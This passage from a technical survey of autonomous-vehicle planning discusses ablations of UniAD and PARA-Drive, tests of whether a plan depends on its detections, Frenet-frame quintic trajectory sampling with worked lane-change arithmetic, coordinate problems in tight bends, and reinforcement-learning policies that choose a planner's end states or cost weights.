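In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) rebuilt UniAD so that they could cut and add links, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They first repaired the collision test. Under the old test, 0.38% of the human drivers' recorded trajectories counted as collisions, because it used a coarse grid and did not rotate the car's outline when the car turned. With the repaired test, removing UniAD's occupancy step lowered the average collision rate from 0.40% to 0.16%. The step had often made the planned path zigzag near groups of objects. The readable occupancy map therefore changed UniAD's plans, but it is doubtful that it made them safer.

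Once the PARA-Drive researchers had also removed a noisy link between mapping and prediction, further changes to the links brought little benefit, and some did harm. PARA-Drive therefore has no links between its modules. Camera images become bird's-eye-view features, and the mapping, prediction, occupancy and planning modules each read those features independently. The planner also receives the command and, optionally, data on the car's own motion. After training, an operator can switch off every module except the planner without changing the plan, because the planner uses none of the other modules' outputs. Switching them off makes the system 2.77 times as fast as UniAD.

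The other modules still matter during training. When the planner used only the shared features, its collision rate was 0.20%. Leaving the occupancy task out of training raised this to 0.64%, and leaving out prediction raised it to 0.60%. Leaving out mapping lowered the rate slightly but raised the share of planned points outside the correct lane from 1.2% to 3.0%. Learning to find vans thus improved the features the planner uses, although finding a particular van on the street has no effect on the plan.

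Weng and colleagues also measured how much worse a learned planner performs when it receives readable outputs instead of features. They removed the bird's-eye-view features and gave the planner one module's output, either in readable form or as queries. When the planner received only the driving command, 5.88% of its plans collided, averaged over three seconds.

| Planner's only information about the scene | Collisions with readable output | Collisions with queries |
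|---|---|---|
| Prediction module (boxes or queries) | 0.97% | 0.14% |
| Mapping module | 1.22% | 0.20% |
| Occupancy module | 1.85% | 0.38% |

The planner had about seven times as many collisions when given boxes as when given queries. Boxes discard details such as hazard lights. They also contain no road layout, while the queries may contain some because they draw on the camera features. Either difference could explain the gap, but the planner given boxes also strayed an average of 1.10 m from the human driver's path, compared with 0.54 m with queries, which fits with it not knowing where the road went. The result for occupancy is weak evidence about P3, which gives its planner a street map and computes overlaps with a fixed formula.

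All of these figures come from recorded drives, most of which go straight ahead. A small network that received the car's own motion and no camera images had a collision rate of 0.20%, half of UniAD's. It did much worse only on turns and lane changes, with 0.94% against 0.15%. Because a system can do well on this test without seeing the road, the results are weak evidence about what information a planner needs.

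### Testing whether a plan used a detection

A screen in a car running PARA-Drive could show a parked van, correctly outlined, while the planned path ran into it. Biswas and colleagues state that, in general, an auxiliary output cannot explain the planner's decisions if the planner does not use it while driving. Weng and colleagues nevertheless write that PARA-Drive does not compromise on interpretability. Their claim holds only if interpretability means being able to display what the perception modules found, rather than knowing what the plan was based on.

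A program could still use the displayed van as a check, by comparing the plan with the van's outline and stopping the car if they conflict. Weng and colleagues list safety checks among the reasons to switch the modules on. The check is not fully independent, because the plan and the outline come from the same features. If those features contain no trace of the van, the system will probably neither outline it nor plan around it.

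Most of the ablations so far compare versions that researchers trained differently. They show what a system needs in order to learn to drive, and a version trained without boxes may learn to drive without them. One can test whether a trained system used a particular detection by deleting it and checking whether the plan changes. In PARA-Drive, deleting a detection would never change the plan.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, ran this test on SparseDrive, a jointly trained system whose planner does read features of detected road users. They erased one road user's features at a time, reran only the planner, and measured the change in the trajectory. They also scored each road user's physical relevance from its type, the detector's confidence, its overlap with the car's corridor and the time to a possible collision. Over 81 frames and about 4,000 detections, erasing a relevant road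 user changed the plan by 4.6% on average, compared with 0.5% for an irrelevant one. SparseDrive's plans therefore depend on its detections, and mostly on detections of relevant road users.

Guo and colleagues also found that the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the plan by 4.8%, as much as an average relevant one. They treat this as reliance on false cues, but the comparison exaggerates the problem because it sets the largest of several dozen values in a frame against an average. When they hid the suspicious detections from the planner, its average distance from the human driver's path grew from 0.89 to 0.96 m, and the collision rate rose from zero to 0.08%. They conclude that distance and collision measures like these cannot detect false cues. But some of the hidden detections may have been useful, as a row of parked cars is for finding the edge of the road.

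Other recent designs try to tie the plan more closely to perception. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes *perception-guided* training, which derives three extra training signals for the planner from the system's own perception outputs. This encourages plans that are consistent with those outputs but does not guarantee them. *Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from 20 typical trajectories and collects information along each, including the distance to every detected vehicle, so box positions affect the plan. The system also uses image features and bird's-eye-view features. Removing any one of these three sources lowered a benchmark score of 90.2 by only 0.5 to 1.1 points, which suggests that the sources largely overlap.

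Some developers are moving away from readable outputs altogether. The system in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) doesn't need hand-labelled 3D boxes. Its collision rate at three seconds was 0.43%, against 0.71% for UniAD. That gap is smaller than the false-alarm rate Weng and colleagues found in the old collision test, but the system also did well in closed-loop simulation. In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026), perception modules help train a driving network to discard irrelevant image detail, such as sky and buildings, and the finished system runs without them. The method improved all six driving models the researchers tried it on. An engineer who later investigated one of these cars would have no perception output from the drive unless somebody had added a separate perception module.

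The most direct way to make a plan depend on a readable statement is to put fixed code between the statement and the plan. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), a vision-language model, which produces text from images, writes a sheet of facts about the scene. A program then removes or shortens any of the planner's candidate paths that conflict with those facts. An engineer can trace each intervention to the fact that caused it. One rule limits how far the car may go based on the free distance stated on the sheet. This rule helped mainly in scenes where the planner was already failing, and it made driving worse where the planner had been doing well.

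## Planning a trajectory in road-aligned coordinates

Fixed code can build the whole trajectory as well as trim the paths a network proposes. *Optimal Trajectory Generation for Dynamic Street Scenarios in a Frenet Frame* (Werling, Ziegler and colleagues, 2010) describes one widely used method, which plans in coordinates that follow the road. Like the cost-based planners already described, it compares many candidate trajectories and sends the one with the lowest cost to the tracking controller. Each candidate is a short formula, so a reader with a calculator can work out what the car would do and why the planner chose or rejected that candidate.

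### Two numbers for a position

The planner measures everything from a reference path, usually the centre of the lane. It gives a position as *s*, the distance along that path, and *d*, the sideways distance from it. One formula turns the pair into a point **x** on the map:

$$\mathbf{x}(s,d) = \mathbf{r}(s) + d\,\mathbf{n}(s)$$

Here **r**(*s*) is the point *s* metres along the path, and **n**(*s*) is an arrow of unit length at right angles to the path there. For *s* = 50 m and *d* = 1.9 m, the position is 1.9 m to the left of the point 50 m along the lane centre.

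In these coordinates a winding lane becomes a straight strip. The edges of a 3.5 m lane have offsets of +1.75 m and −1.75 m in every bend, so a planner can check whether the car leaves the lane by comparing offsets. The approach remains common. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026), a simulator in which people drive among automated cars, stores all positions in ordinary map coordinates but converts them for its planners, which usually work in road-aligned coordinates.

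Engineers call this the Frenet frame, using the name slightly loosely. In the strict version, the Frenet–Serret frame, the arrow points towards the inside of the bend. *A Universal Formulation for Path-Parametric Planning and Control* (2024) explains that it therefore flips where a left bend becomes a right bend, and has no defined direction where the curvature is zero. Werling and colleagues avoid both problems with an arrow that always points left.

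The planner can now handle sideways and lengthwise motion separately. It works out *d* and *s* as functions of time, combines them with the formula above, and examines the resulting trajectory on the map.

### The smoothest curve between two states

The method rates the discomfort of a sideways movement lasting *T* seconds by its squared jerk, added up over time:

$$J = \int_0^T \dddot{d}(t)^2\,dt$$

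The movement must start from the car's present offset, sideways speed and sideways acceleration, and finish at a chosen offset, speed and acceleration. A quintic, or fifth-degree polynomial, has six coefficients, so exactly one quintic meets these six conditions.

That quintic also has the lowest *J* of all the curves that fit. To see why, let *p* be the quintic and let η be any alteration that leaves the start and end states as they are. The altered curve has squared jerk

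$$J(p+\eta) = J(p) + 2\int_0^T \dddot{p}\,\dddot{\eta}\,dt + \int_0^T \dddot{\eta}^{\,2}\,dt$$

Integrating the middle term by parts three times turns it into an integral of η multiplied by the sixth derivative of *p*. The sixth derivative of a quintic is zero, so the middle term vanishes. The last term is a square and cannot be negative. Therefore, no alteration can make the ride less jerky.

Low jerk alone would favour endless, barely perceptible lane changes. Werling and colleagues add a charge for time and a charge for finishing away from the reference path:

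$$C_d = k_j J + k_t T + k_d d_1^2$$

Here *d*₁ is the offset at the end, and an engineer sets the three weights *k*. The best curve is still a quintic, because any other curve with the same duration and the same start and end states has the same last two terms but a larger first term.

Lengthwise motion works the same way with different targets. To follow another vehicle, the planner aims for a point behind it, at a fixed distance plus a gap that grows with speed. To merge, it aims for the midpoint between two vehicles in the next lane before moving in. To stop, it aims for the stop line with zero speed and acceleration. When the road ahead is clear, the planner leaves the end position free. This removes one condition, so a fourth-degree polynomial suffices. The cost then penalises the difference between the final speed and the desired speed.

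### Generating, rejecting and choosing

The planner generates a grid of end states and durations from the start because the single best curve, which it could calculate directly, might run into a parked van, and it would then need a second-best one. Five end offsets and four durations give 20 sideways curves, and five final speeds and four durations give 20 lengthwise curves. Pairing every sideways curve with every lengthwise one gives 400 trajectories. A learned policy can replace this search by choosing the end state itself, as Lim and colleagues' policy does for one-second plans.

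The planner first discards sideways and lengthwise curves with excessive acceleration, using limits cautious enough to leave the tracking controller some room for corrections. It then combines the remaining curves, converts the results to map coordinates, and discards trajectories that bend more tightly than the car can steer or that would bring the car too close to another object. From those that remain, it selects the trajectory with the lowest total cost, which is a weighted sum of the sideways and lengthwise costs.

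If two goals apply at once, such as holding a speed and following the car in front, the planner finds the best trajectory for each. It then uses the one with the lower initial longitudinal jerk, which in practice is the more cautious one.

Werling and colleagues deliberately kept obstacles out of the cost and checked only whether each trajectory collides. They argue that penalties for coming near an obstacle tend to need complicated tuning and to produce unpredictable behaviour. But a yes-or-no test alone would let the car pass obstacles at exactly the minimum distance, so they enlarge the car's outline slightly for moments further in the future. The planner then leaves extra room early on, and obstacles seem to back away as the car approaches.

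### A lane change in numbers

The numbers in this example are the author's arithmetic, with weights chosen for illustration. A car drives along the centre of its lane on a straight road and has to move to the centre of the next lane, 3.5 m away. The new lane's centre becomes the reference path, so the car's offset is suddenly 3.5 m and its target is zero. If the car has no sideways speed or acceleration at the start, the quintic is

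$$d(t) = 3.5\,(1 - 10u^3 + 15u^4 - 6u^5), \qquad u = t/T$$

For a shift of *D* metres, this curve has a peak sideways acceleration of 5.77 *D*/*T*² and a squared jerk of 720 *D*²/*T*⁵. With *k_j* = 0.1 and *k_t* = 1, four possible durations compare as follows.

| Duration | Peak sideways acceleration | Squared jerk *J* | Jerk cost | Time cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 5.1 m/s² | 275.6 | 27.6 | 2 | 29.6 |
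| 3 s | 2.2 m/s² | 36.3 | 3.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| 4 s | 1.3 m/s² | 8.6 | 0.9 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 5 s | 0.8 m/s² | 2.8 | 0.3 | 5 | 5.3 |

The planner picks the four-second lane change, and an engineer can see why by subtracting one row from another. Finishing a second earlier would lower the time term by 1 but raise the jerk term by about 2.8. Taking a second longer would lower the jerk term by about 0.6 but raise the time term by 1. The engineer can also work out that the planner would have picked the three-second lane change only if *k_t* were above about 2.8.

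Rejections are equally easy to trace if the planner logs them. Suppose a car coming up behind in the next lane makes only the four-second trajectory unsafe. The planner would then choose the five-second trajectory, which has the lowest cost of those left, and log the predicted collision that ruled out the four-second one. This record gives a stronger kind of reason than an attention map can, because the planner made the decision by comparing costs.

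An engineer can also use this arithmetic to find weights that need changing. With *k_d* = 1, finishing on the new lane's centre has a cost of 4.86, compared with 4.88 for finishing half a metre short. Finishing a quarter of a metre short has a cost of only 4.81, so a planner with a grid fine enough to include that endpoint would leave the car off centre. The engineer would have to raise *k_d* to about 2 to correct this.

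None of these cost terms depends on how fast the car is travelling. The lane change takes four seconds whether the car covers 56 m of road at 50 km/h or 133 m at 120 km/h. Werling and colleagues wanted this for highway driving, where the timing of a manoeuvre should not depend on the absolute speed of the traffic.

"Smoothest" here means lowest total squared jerk. The quintic begins and ends with a jerk of 3.3 m/s³. Autoware's four-phase shift, described earlier, could cover the same 3.5 m in the same four seconds without exceeding 1.75 m/s³, although its total squared jerk would be 12.3 instead of 8.6. An engineer who cares most about peak jerk would choose the Autoware curve.

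### Keeping to the plan

The planner computes a new trajectory about ten times a second. If each new plan differed a little from the last, a four-second trajectory would poorly predict where the car will be in four seconds, and checking it would be less useful. This can happen with planners that build trajectories from other families of curves, because the best trajectory under their cost function usually lies outside the family, and each new plan approximates it slightly differently. Werling and colleagues show how a car that replans infrequently in this way can overshoot the lane centre.

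Their own planner avoids this through temporal consistency, meaning that each new plan is the unfinished part of the old one unless something has changed. The argument uses Bellman's principle of optimality. Suppose that one second into the lane change, another way to finish had a lower cost than the remaining three seconds of the plan. Then the first second plus this better finish would have had a lower cost than the original plan. The quintic with the same end state and total duration would have had an even lower cost, so the planner would have chosen it at the start.

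The argument depends on each plan starting from a point on the previous trajectory, so that a small tracking error doesn't create a new planning problem. It also depends on the end times staying fixed on the clock, for example at every full second, so that the previous plan's end time remains among the candidates. If the planner always considered end times two, three, four or five seconds from now, a four-second plan would have 3.9 seconds left after a tenth of a second, and that end time would no longer be a candidate.

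The guarantee covers only plans that no obstacle affects. When a car ahead brakes, the planner should change the plan, so a planned trajectory is a less reliable forecast of the vehicle's motion in heavy traffic than on an empty road.

In the original tests, Werling and colleagues ran the planner on a real car, Junior, without obstacles. Because of the risk, they tested it in highway traffic only in simulation. For that test, they switched off the software layer that normally makes longer-term decisions and set the desired speed 5 m/s above that of the traffic. Between runs, they changed only the ratio of the weights on sideways and lengthwise costs. When the weights were about equal, the car stayed well-behaved behind the vehicle in front. When the lengthwise cost counted for far more, the car wove past slower vehicles, and the researchers call part of that drive reckless.

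### Frenetix

*FRENETIX* (Trauth, Moller and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source planner of this kind. It samples end offsets, final speeds and durations, connects them with the same polynomials, and extends every trajectory to a common length so that their costs are comparable.

Its feasibility check limits acceleration, curvature, how fast the curvature changes and how fast the car turns. The curvature limit follows from the car's tightest turn, which has a radius of 4 m for a wheelbase of 2.8 m and a maximum steering angle of 35 degrees.

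Frenetix then computes the costs, sorts the feasible trajectories from lowest to highest cost and tests them for collisions in that order. It selects the first one that neither hits anything nor leaves the road, so most trajectories never need the slow collision test. For each pair of successive time steps, the test draws a box around the space the car occupies at both, because a trajectory can be clear at both moments and still hit something in between.

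Unlike the 2010 planner, Frenetix can penalize closeness to obstacles and the estimated probability of a collision, in addition to jerk, acceleration, speed error and distance from the reference path. An experiment in overtaking a slower vehicle, which was travelling at 13 m/s, gives some support to the earlier warning about tuning. A higher weight on collision probability made the car pass at a greater distance, while a high weight on closeness to obstacles kept it from overtaking at all. When the researchers added an oncoming vehicle, the car overtook in time with a high weight on speed, but with a low weight it pulled back in and tried again after five seconds. No setting in the comparison caused a collision, but the car failed the task when the researchers removed either the speed cost or the collision-probability cost.

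An engineer can read each of these decisions from the cost terms. But the collision probability depends on predictions that may come from a neural network. If they do, the log contains the estimate but not the reason for it, as with P3's occupancy map.

In 1,750 simulated scenarios, with one set of weights and no tuning, Frenetix solved 1,539 (88%). It collided in 143, found no feasible solution in 39 and ran out of time in 29. Trauth and colleagues attribute about 40% of the collisions to wrong predictions or to other vehicles. They attribute the remaining 86 or so, about 5% of all scenarios, mainly to missing features and poor weights. Rejecting colliding trajectories is not enough to guarantee safety, because sometimes every candidate collides. In that case, Frenetix looks for the trajectory with the lowest risk, computed from the probability of a collision and the harm it would do. If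 it has no predictions, it brakes while keeping its current offset from the path.

Computation time is no longer an obstacle to the method. On a fast desktop computer, the C++ version generated, checked and scored 800 trajectories in about 8 milliseconds, against 458 for a Python version on a single processor core. The researchers also installed Frenetix in a Volkswagen van in place of Autoware's planner. The van accelerated from rest, entered a bend and braked in it. Although nobody had tuned the tracking controller for the van, the van's speed was usually within 0.025 m/s of the plan. Sideways errors were on the scale of a centimetre, while lengthwise errors reached tens of centimetres. On a gentle drive, then, an engineer can learn a good deal about the actual gap beside a parked van by checking the planned gap.

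### Inside a tight bend

Road-aligned coordinates distort distance wherever the road curves. On a bend of radius *R*, a car that keeps *d* metres to the inside of the reference path drives round a smaller circle, of radius *R* − *d*. With κ = 1/*R* for the path's curvature, counted so that positive *d* lies on the inside, the car's true speed is

$$v = \dot s\,\frac{1-\kappa d}{\cos\Delta\theta}$$

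Here *ṡ* is the rate of progress along the path and Δθ is the angle between the car's heading and the path. If the path turns with a radius of 10 m, as it might at a junction, the factor 1 − κ*d* is 0.65 for a car driving parallel to the path and 3.5 m inside it. Progress of 5 m/s along the path then means a true speed of 3.25 m/s. A car 3.5 m outside the path would have to drive at 6.75 m/s to make the same progress. A program that compared *ṡ* with a speed limit would overestimate the first car's speed and underestimate the second's.

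Comfort has the same problem. A car that follows the path exactly at 5 m/s has no sideways acceleration in *d*, because its offset stays at zero, but its passengers still feel 2.5 m/s² from the bend. *Optimal Trajectory Generation for Autonomous Vehicles Under Centripetal Acceleration Constraints* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) includes this acceleration in a single-lane planner, so that the car slows down before a curve.

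At the centre of the bend, where *d* equals *R*, the factor is zero. Every point on the arc is equally far from the centre, so a car there has no single value of *s*. Beyond the centre, the factor is negative. *An Efficient Generation Method based on Dynamic Curvature of the Reference Curve* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car at an offset of twice the radius, which moves backwards relative to the path as *s* increases. The paper also shows a car taking a 90-degree turn well inside the reference path. The car's nearest point on the path jumps from before the corner to after it.

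These places can lie on the road itself, particularly at wide junctions where the turning lane bends sharply. Würsching and Althoff (2024), in *Robust and Efficient Curvilinear Coordinate Transformation with Guaranteed Map Coverage*, warn that a planner may convert an obstacle's position there incorrectly and then check for collisions using the wrong position. A log in road-aligned coordinates could then show a clear path even though a vehicle was in the way.

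A planner can partly avoid this problem by generating trajectories in road-aligned coordinates and testing them on the map, because the conversion from *s* and *d* to the map always has exactly one answer and only the reverse conversion can fail. Truong, Mai and colleagues (2023) take this approach in *PaaS*, which describes their entry in a public driving competition in the CARLA simulator. They use the costs from 2010 but cover each vehicle with three circles and check for overlaps in map coordinates. *Off the Beaten Track* (2023) describes a similar arrangement for a vehicle that follows a known path around obstacles. The planner still needs the reverse conversion to find the car's own *s* and *d* whenever it adopts a new reference path.

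### Repairing the reference path

Maps usually store a lane centre as a list of points joined by straight lines. The direction changes suddenly at each point, so a car that followed the line exactly would have to turn its wheels in jerks. Rounding the corners is not quite enough, because when a car is away from the reference path, the curvature of its trajectory depends on how quickly the path's own curvature changes. If that rate jumps, the required steering angle jumps too.

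Zhang and colleagues' 2021 planner therefore smooths the path first. It joins the map points with spiral curves and looks for a short, gently bending line that stays within a set distance of the original points. They demonstrate it on a U-turn with a 10 m radius, after randomly shifting the map points by up to 10 cm to imitate map errors.

Smoothing of this sort does not guarantee that the centre of a bend lies off the road. Reiter and Diehl (2021), in *Parameterization Approach of the Frenet Transformation for Model Predictive Control*, ensure that it does by moving the reference path sideways. They keep κ*d* well below 1 everywhere the car can go, because numerical errors grow as it approaches 1. In their test, a race car had to take a curve as fast as possible from 40 starting positions. The optimisation software failed in 40% of cases with a path near the road's centre and in none with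 the shifted path. The average computing time fell from 611 to 471 milliseconds, still too slow for a planner that has to produce ten plans a second.

Würsching and Althoff's method smooths the line of lane-centre points, picks evenly spaced points from the result and smooths again, without heavy optimisation. Each round cuts the corner a little more and makes the bend gentler. The procedure finishes when the bend's radius at every point exceeds the distance to the road edge on the inside, because each position on that part of the road then has one pair of coordinates. Würsching and Althoff prove that repeated rounds lead to this condition. But the algorithm also stops if another round might push the path across the road edge, so it has to meet the condition before then.

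Sun and colleagues correct the trajectory without changing the path. Wherever κ*d* is 1 or more, their program converts the trajectory point to map coordinates and back. If several points on the path are equally close to the trajectory point, the program uses the one furthest along the path, so the corrected trajectory skips the part of the bend that causes the problem.

Once the path is moved, the term *k_d d*₁², which was meant to bring the car to the lane centre, draws it towards a line that cuts the corner. A logged *d* of zero no longer means that the car was in the middle of its lane, so an investigator would need a record of the path as well as of *s* and *d*. Reiter and Diehl acknowledge that a shifted path may be unwanted and suggest correcting for it with an offset.

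### Slow driving, stopping and open ground

At very low speed, a planner can't treat sideways and lengthwise motion as independent, because a car can't slide sideways. The four-second lane change has a peak sideways speed of 1.6 m/s. By the author's arithmetic, a car moving along the road at 15 m/s reaches that by pointing only 6 degrees away from the road's direction. At 1 m/s, it would have to point 59 degrees away and at one stage turn with a radius of about 1.1 m. The curvature check would reject this trajectory and most others like it.

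Below a certain speed, Werling and colleagues' planner switches to a mode in which *d* depends on *s* instead of time, so the car stops moving sideways when it stops moving forwards. The sideways curve is still a quintic, but its cost increases with the length of road it takes.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) object that sampled polynomials give an engineer too little control over a trajectory, and they list problems with stopping and with unexpected acceleration or braking. A calculation for this report shows how a stopping problem can happen. A car travelling at 10 m/s is 20 m from a stop line. A quintic that ends at the line after four seconds slows the car steadily, but one that ends there after six seconds takes it about 25 cm past the line and then back. A check for reversing would reject the second curve, but if the planner had no better duration on its list, it could not stop at the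 line. Zhang and colleagues keep the road-aligned coordinates but build the lengthwise motion from many short pieces, each with constant jerk, so that an optimiser can shape every part of it.

Road-aligned coordinates also make steering limits harder to handle in such an optimiser. A planner that generates candidate paths and rejects some later can test their curvature on the map, but an optimiser needs the limits during its search. A steering limit that is simple on the map becomes a complicated expression in *s* and *d*. *Optimal Vehicle Path Planning Using Quadratic Optimization for Baidu Apollo Open Platform* (2021) deals with this by estimating bounds on the road-aligned variables that should keep the path drivable.

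A car park or building site may have no lane centre to measure from, so the planner needs another program to supply a reference path. The planner's trajectories can only be variations on that path. Würsching and Althoff note that some planners switch to ordinary map coordinates when a bend is too sharp.

*Optimal Vehicle Trajectory Planning for Static Obstacle Avoidance using Nonlinear Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a program, developed at the carmaker XPeng, that plans in map coordinates throughout. The program represents the trajectory as a chain of states, each with a position, heading, curvature, speed and acceleration. An optimiser adjusts all the states together and applies the steering and acceleration limits directly. It produces a six-second trajectory in about 10 milliseconds on a desktop processor or 20 on a computer made for cars. The program handles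 only stationary obstacles, and a later step adjusts the speed for moving ones. It still penalises distance from the road's centre line, but a sharp bend in that line no longer makes a position ambiguous.

The objective remains readable because the optimiser minimises a weighted sum of terms for jerk, cornering, distance from the centre line and speed error. But it reaches a single trajectory by repeated adjustment and does not produce a list of complete alternatives with their scores. To explain why the car took four seconds to change lanes instead of three, an engineer would have to construct the three-second trajectory and calculate its score.

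## Learned policies that set a planner's parameters

Engineers who build a sampling planner normally decide which end states it tries and how heavily it weighs jerk, time and risk. A learned policy can take over either decision. In an end-state design, the policy picks the end state, and fixed code computes the trajectory to it. In a weight-setting design, the planner still generates and compares its own candidates, but the policy adjusts the cost weights as the car drives. In both designs, the network outputs a few numbers with defined meanings, and anyone with the formulas can recompute the resulting motion.

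### Picking the end of the trajectory

The highway policy that Moghadam and colleagues published in 2020 outputs a final speed, a final sideways position and an arrival time. The network produces each as a number *a* between −1 and 1, which fixed code stretches over a permitted range:

$$x = x_{\min} + \frac{a+1}{2}\,(x_{\max}-x_{\min})$$

If the permitted speeds ran from 10 to 30 m/s, for example, an output of 0.5 would mean 25 m/s. The planner then connects the car's current state to the chosen end state with the polynomials described in the previous section.

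The policy's input is a table of 30 numbers for each of the last 30 time steps. Two of the numbers give the car's own position, and the other 28 give the relative positions of vehicles in 14 regions around it. The table does not include the road's curvature, so the policy's choices do not depend on the shape of the road, but the policy also cannot slow down for a bend.

Its main competitor was a rule-based planner like the one Moghadam and Elkaim describe in *An Autonomous Driving Framework for Long-term Decision-making and Short-term Trajectory Planning* (2020). One rule sets a speed that keeps a safe gap, and another decides on lane changes by weighing how much they would make other drivers brake. The planner then tries a grid of end states, built from the same three quantities, and chooses among them much as Werling and colleagues' planner does. The framework also has a supervisor that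 triggers a new trajectory if the time to a possible collision falls too low.

Moghadam and colleagues tuned this planner once for caution and once for speed. They ran both versions, along with the end-state policy and a policy that gives only lane commands, through 1,000 random highway scenarios in the CARLA simulator and scored each out of 100.

| Driver | Speed | Safety | Comfort | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
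| Cautious rules | 55 | 58 | 81 | 65 |
| Fast rules | 81 | 28 | 47 | 52 |
| Lane-command policy | 74 | 41 | 70 | 62 |
| End-state policy | 76 | 52 | 78 | 69 |

The end-state policy has the best average because it drove much faster than the cautious planner and scored only slightly lower on comfort and safety. The average weights all three scores equally. If safety counted three times as much as each of the others, the cautious planner would tie with it. The safety score measures how closely the car followed other vehicles, in time to collision, not how often it crashed. The researchers tuned the rule-based planner by trial and error, so better tuning might have closed the four-point gap.

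Individual scenes show more clearly where the advantage came from. In one, the car was stuck behind two slow vehicles that were driving off-centre. All the rule-based planner's candidates ended at lane centres, so none led through the gap between the vehicles. The end-state policy drove through it, scoring 87 for speed against the cautious planner's 70, but only 36 for safety against 65. A finer grid of candidates would also have included a path through the gap. The researchers object that this would take too much computation, but the planner that Trauth and colleagues used in 2024 generates, checks and scores around 800 candidates in about 16 milliseconds. In another scene, the end-state policy moved into a slower lane to reach an empty one beyond it. The lane-command policy did the same, so the manoeuvre resulted from training on long-term reward, not from the choice of output.

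Moghadam and colleagues write that a policy drives unsteadily when it outputs steering and throttle, but they did not test such a policy. Their results therefore cannot show that an end state is a better output than control commands. Lim and colleagues later compared the two.

### Learning from random trajectories

*Optimizing Trajectories for Highway Driving with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mirchevska, Werling and Boedecker, 2022) comes closer to such a comparison. Its policy gives the planning method of Werling et al. (2010) four numbers: a target speed, a target sideways position, and separate durations for the lengthwise and sideways movements. The policy chooses new values every second, so the car drives only the first second of each trajectory.

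In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and never tries anything out during training. Here the recordings held about 500,000 samples from a simulated car that had chosen its trajectories at random. Fixed code limited the random target speeds to those the car could reach. For a car that is not accelerating at the start, the standard curve has a peak acceleration of

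$$a_{\text{peak}} = \frac{3}{2}\,\frac{|\Delta v|}{T}$$

where Δ*v* is the change in speed and *T* the duration. With a limit of 3 m/s² and four seconds available, the speed may therefore change by at most 8 m/s. The same cap stays in place when the trained policy drives, although the policy very rarely asks for more.

The researchers tested ten trained copies of the policy in 80 highway scenarios with 10 to 80 other vehicles. The policy drove without collisions and had a higher average speed than four other drivers at every traffic density. Those drivers included a rule-based one and a policy limited to lane commands. When a vehicle cut in front of it twice, the policy adapted both times. When slower traffic boxed it in, it slowed down and then moved through to the free lane.

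Mirchevska and colleagues also collected data by choosing random throttle and steering commands every 0.2 seconds. Most runs ended in a violation before the car gained any speed, and a policy trained on these recordings never learned to drive without failing. Random choices of end states still produce something that looks like driving, so those recordings contain useful examples. The result is weaker evidence about control commands in general, because Roach, which learned by acting in a simulator rather than from random recordings, outputs steering and acceleration and drives well.

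A policy trained on recordings without any collisions or departures from the road crashed after about five seconds, because the recordings contained no evidence that crashing was bad. The best results came when about 30% of the samples ended in such failures, and larger shares made the policy overly cautious.

The system checks each trajectory before driving it. In the experiments, an unsafe trajectory ended the run as a failure. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on a road something else would have to take over.

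### Overtaking a car that blocks

In *Trajectory Planning Using Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Racing*, Ögretmen, Chen and colleagues (2024) simulated a straight track 15 m wide, on which a car tries to pass an opponent that steers to block it. A learned policy outputs the state the car should have in 2.5 seconds: its sideways position, speed and acceleration, and its speed along the track.

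The conventional planner generates 800 candidates and needs a prediction of the opponent's path to choose among them. No such prediction can be right when the opponent reacts to every move. The best of the six planner settings tested passed nearly every time against mild blocking, but none succeeded in more than 30% of starts against the most aggressive opponent. The learned policy succeeded in 92%. It swerved to one side, waited for the opponent to follow and passed on the other. It also took 1.5 milliseconds per plan, compared with 26 for the conventional planner. A copy trained against one level of aggressiveness instead of several did clearly worse against the most aggressive opponent, and the researchers warn that an opponent who blocks in some other way might also lower the success rate.

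With exact information about the opponent, the policy's trajectories were always feasible. When the researchers added noise to the opponent's measured speed, about 15% of runs ended because the policy had asked for a trajectory that the car could not drive or that left the track. They therefore added a safety layer. If the policy's trajectory fails the feasibility check, the layer generates the conventional planner's candidates, removes those that fail the same check and picks the one closest to what the policy wanted:

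$$C = \int_0^T \left(s_{\text{policy}}-s\right)^2+\left(d_{\text{policy}}-d\right)^2\,dt$$

This removed all the infeasible trajectories and brought the success rate nearly back to its level without noise. But the layer does not test for collisions. A collision test needs a prediction of the opponent, and the policy gained its advantage in the duel by doing without one.

### Successors that correct the policy's choice

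More recent designs place stronger fixed code behind the policy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR*, let the policy choose only a target sideways position, within set limits. A rule supplies the target speed, usually that of the vehicle in front. Before anything moves, the program computes the reachable set, which contains the positions and speeds the car can attain without a collision, and trims it where other vehicles are likely to be. If the planned final speed lies outside the set, the program moves it to the nearest permitted value:

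$$\tilde v = \max\left(\min(v,\,v_{\max}),\,v_{\min}\right)$$

It then checks the speed at every intermediate step, recalculating the curve where necessary, and an optimiser refines the result. In simulated high-speed lane changes, the final trajectories stayed out of the high-risk areas. Those areas are based on predictions of other vehicles, so a wrong prediction would misplace their boundaries. Because the policy's output is only a first proposal, an investigator would need a log of both that output and the corrected trajectory.

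In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Guided Model Predictive Control for Preventing Overtakes in Autonomous Racing*, Xi, Liao and Ersal (2026) describe a learned policy that defends a lead by outputting several points ahead on the track, in road-aligned coordinates. Model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises the next few moments of driving using a model of the car, then penalises distance from those points as one of several terms. It may depart from the points to keep the car on the track, and the points cannot override its limits on tyre force. In simulation, a faster opponent took an average of 14.6 seconds to get past, compared with 8.8 seconds when the same controller ran without the learned points. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is not the strongest possible defender.

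### Changing the weights instead

Trauth and colleagues left the end states to the Frenetix planner and trained a policy to adjust its cost weights. At each time step of 0.1 seconds, the policy outputs a small change *a* for every weight *w*, and fixed code keeps the result between a minimum and a maximum:

$$w_i^{t} = \min\left(w_i^{\max},\;\max\left(w_i^{\min},\;w_i^{t-1}+a_i^{t}\right)\right)$$

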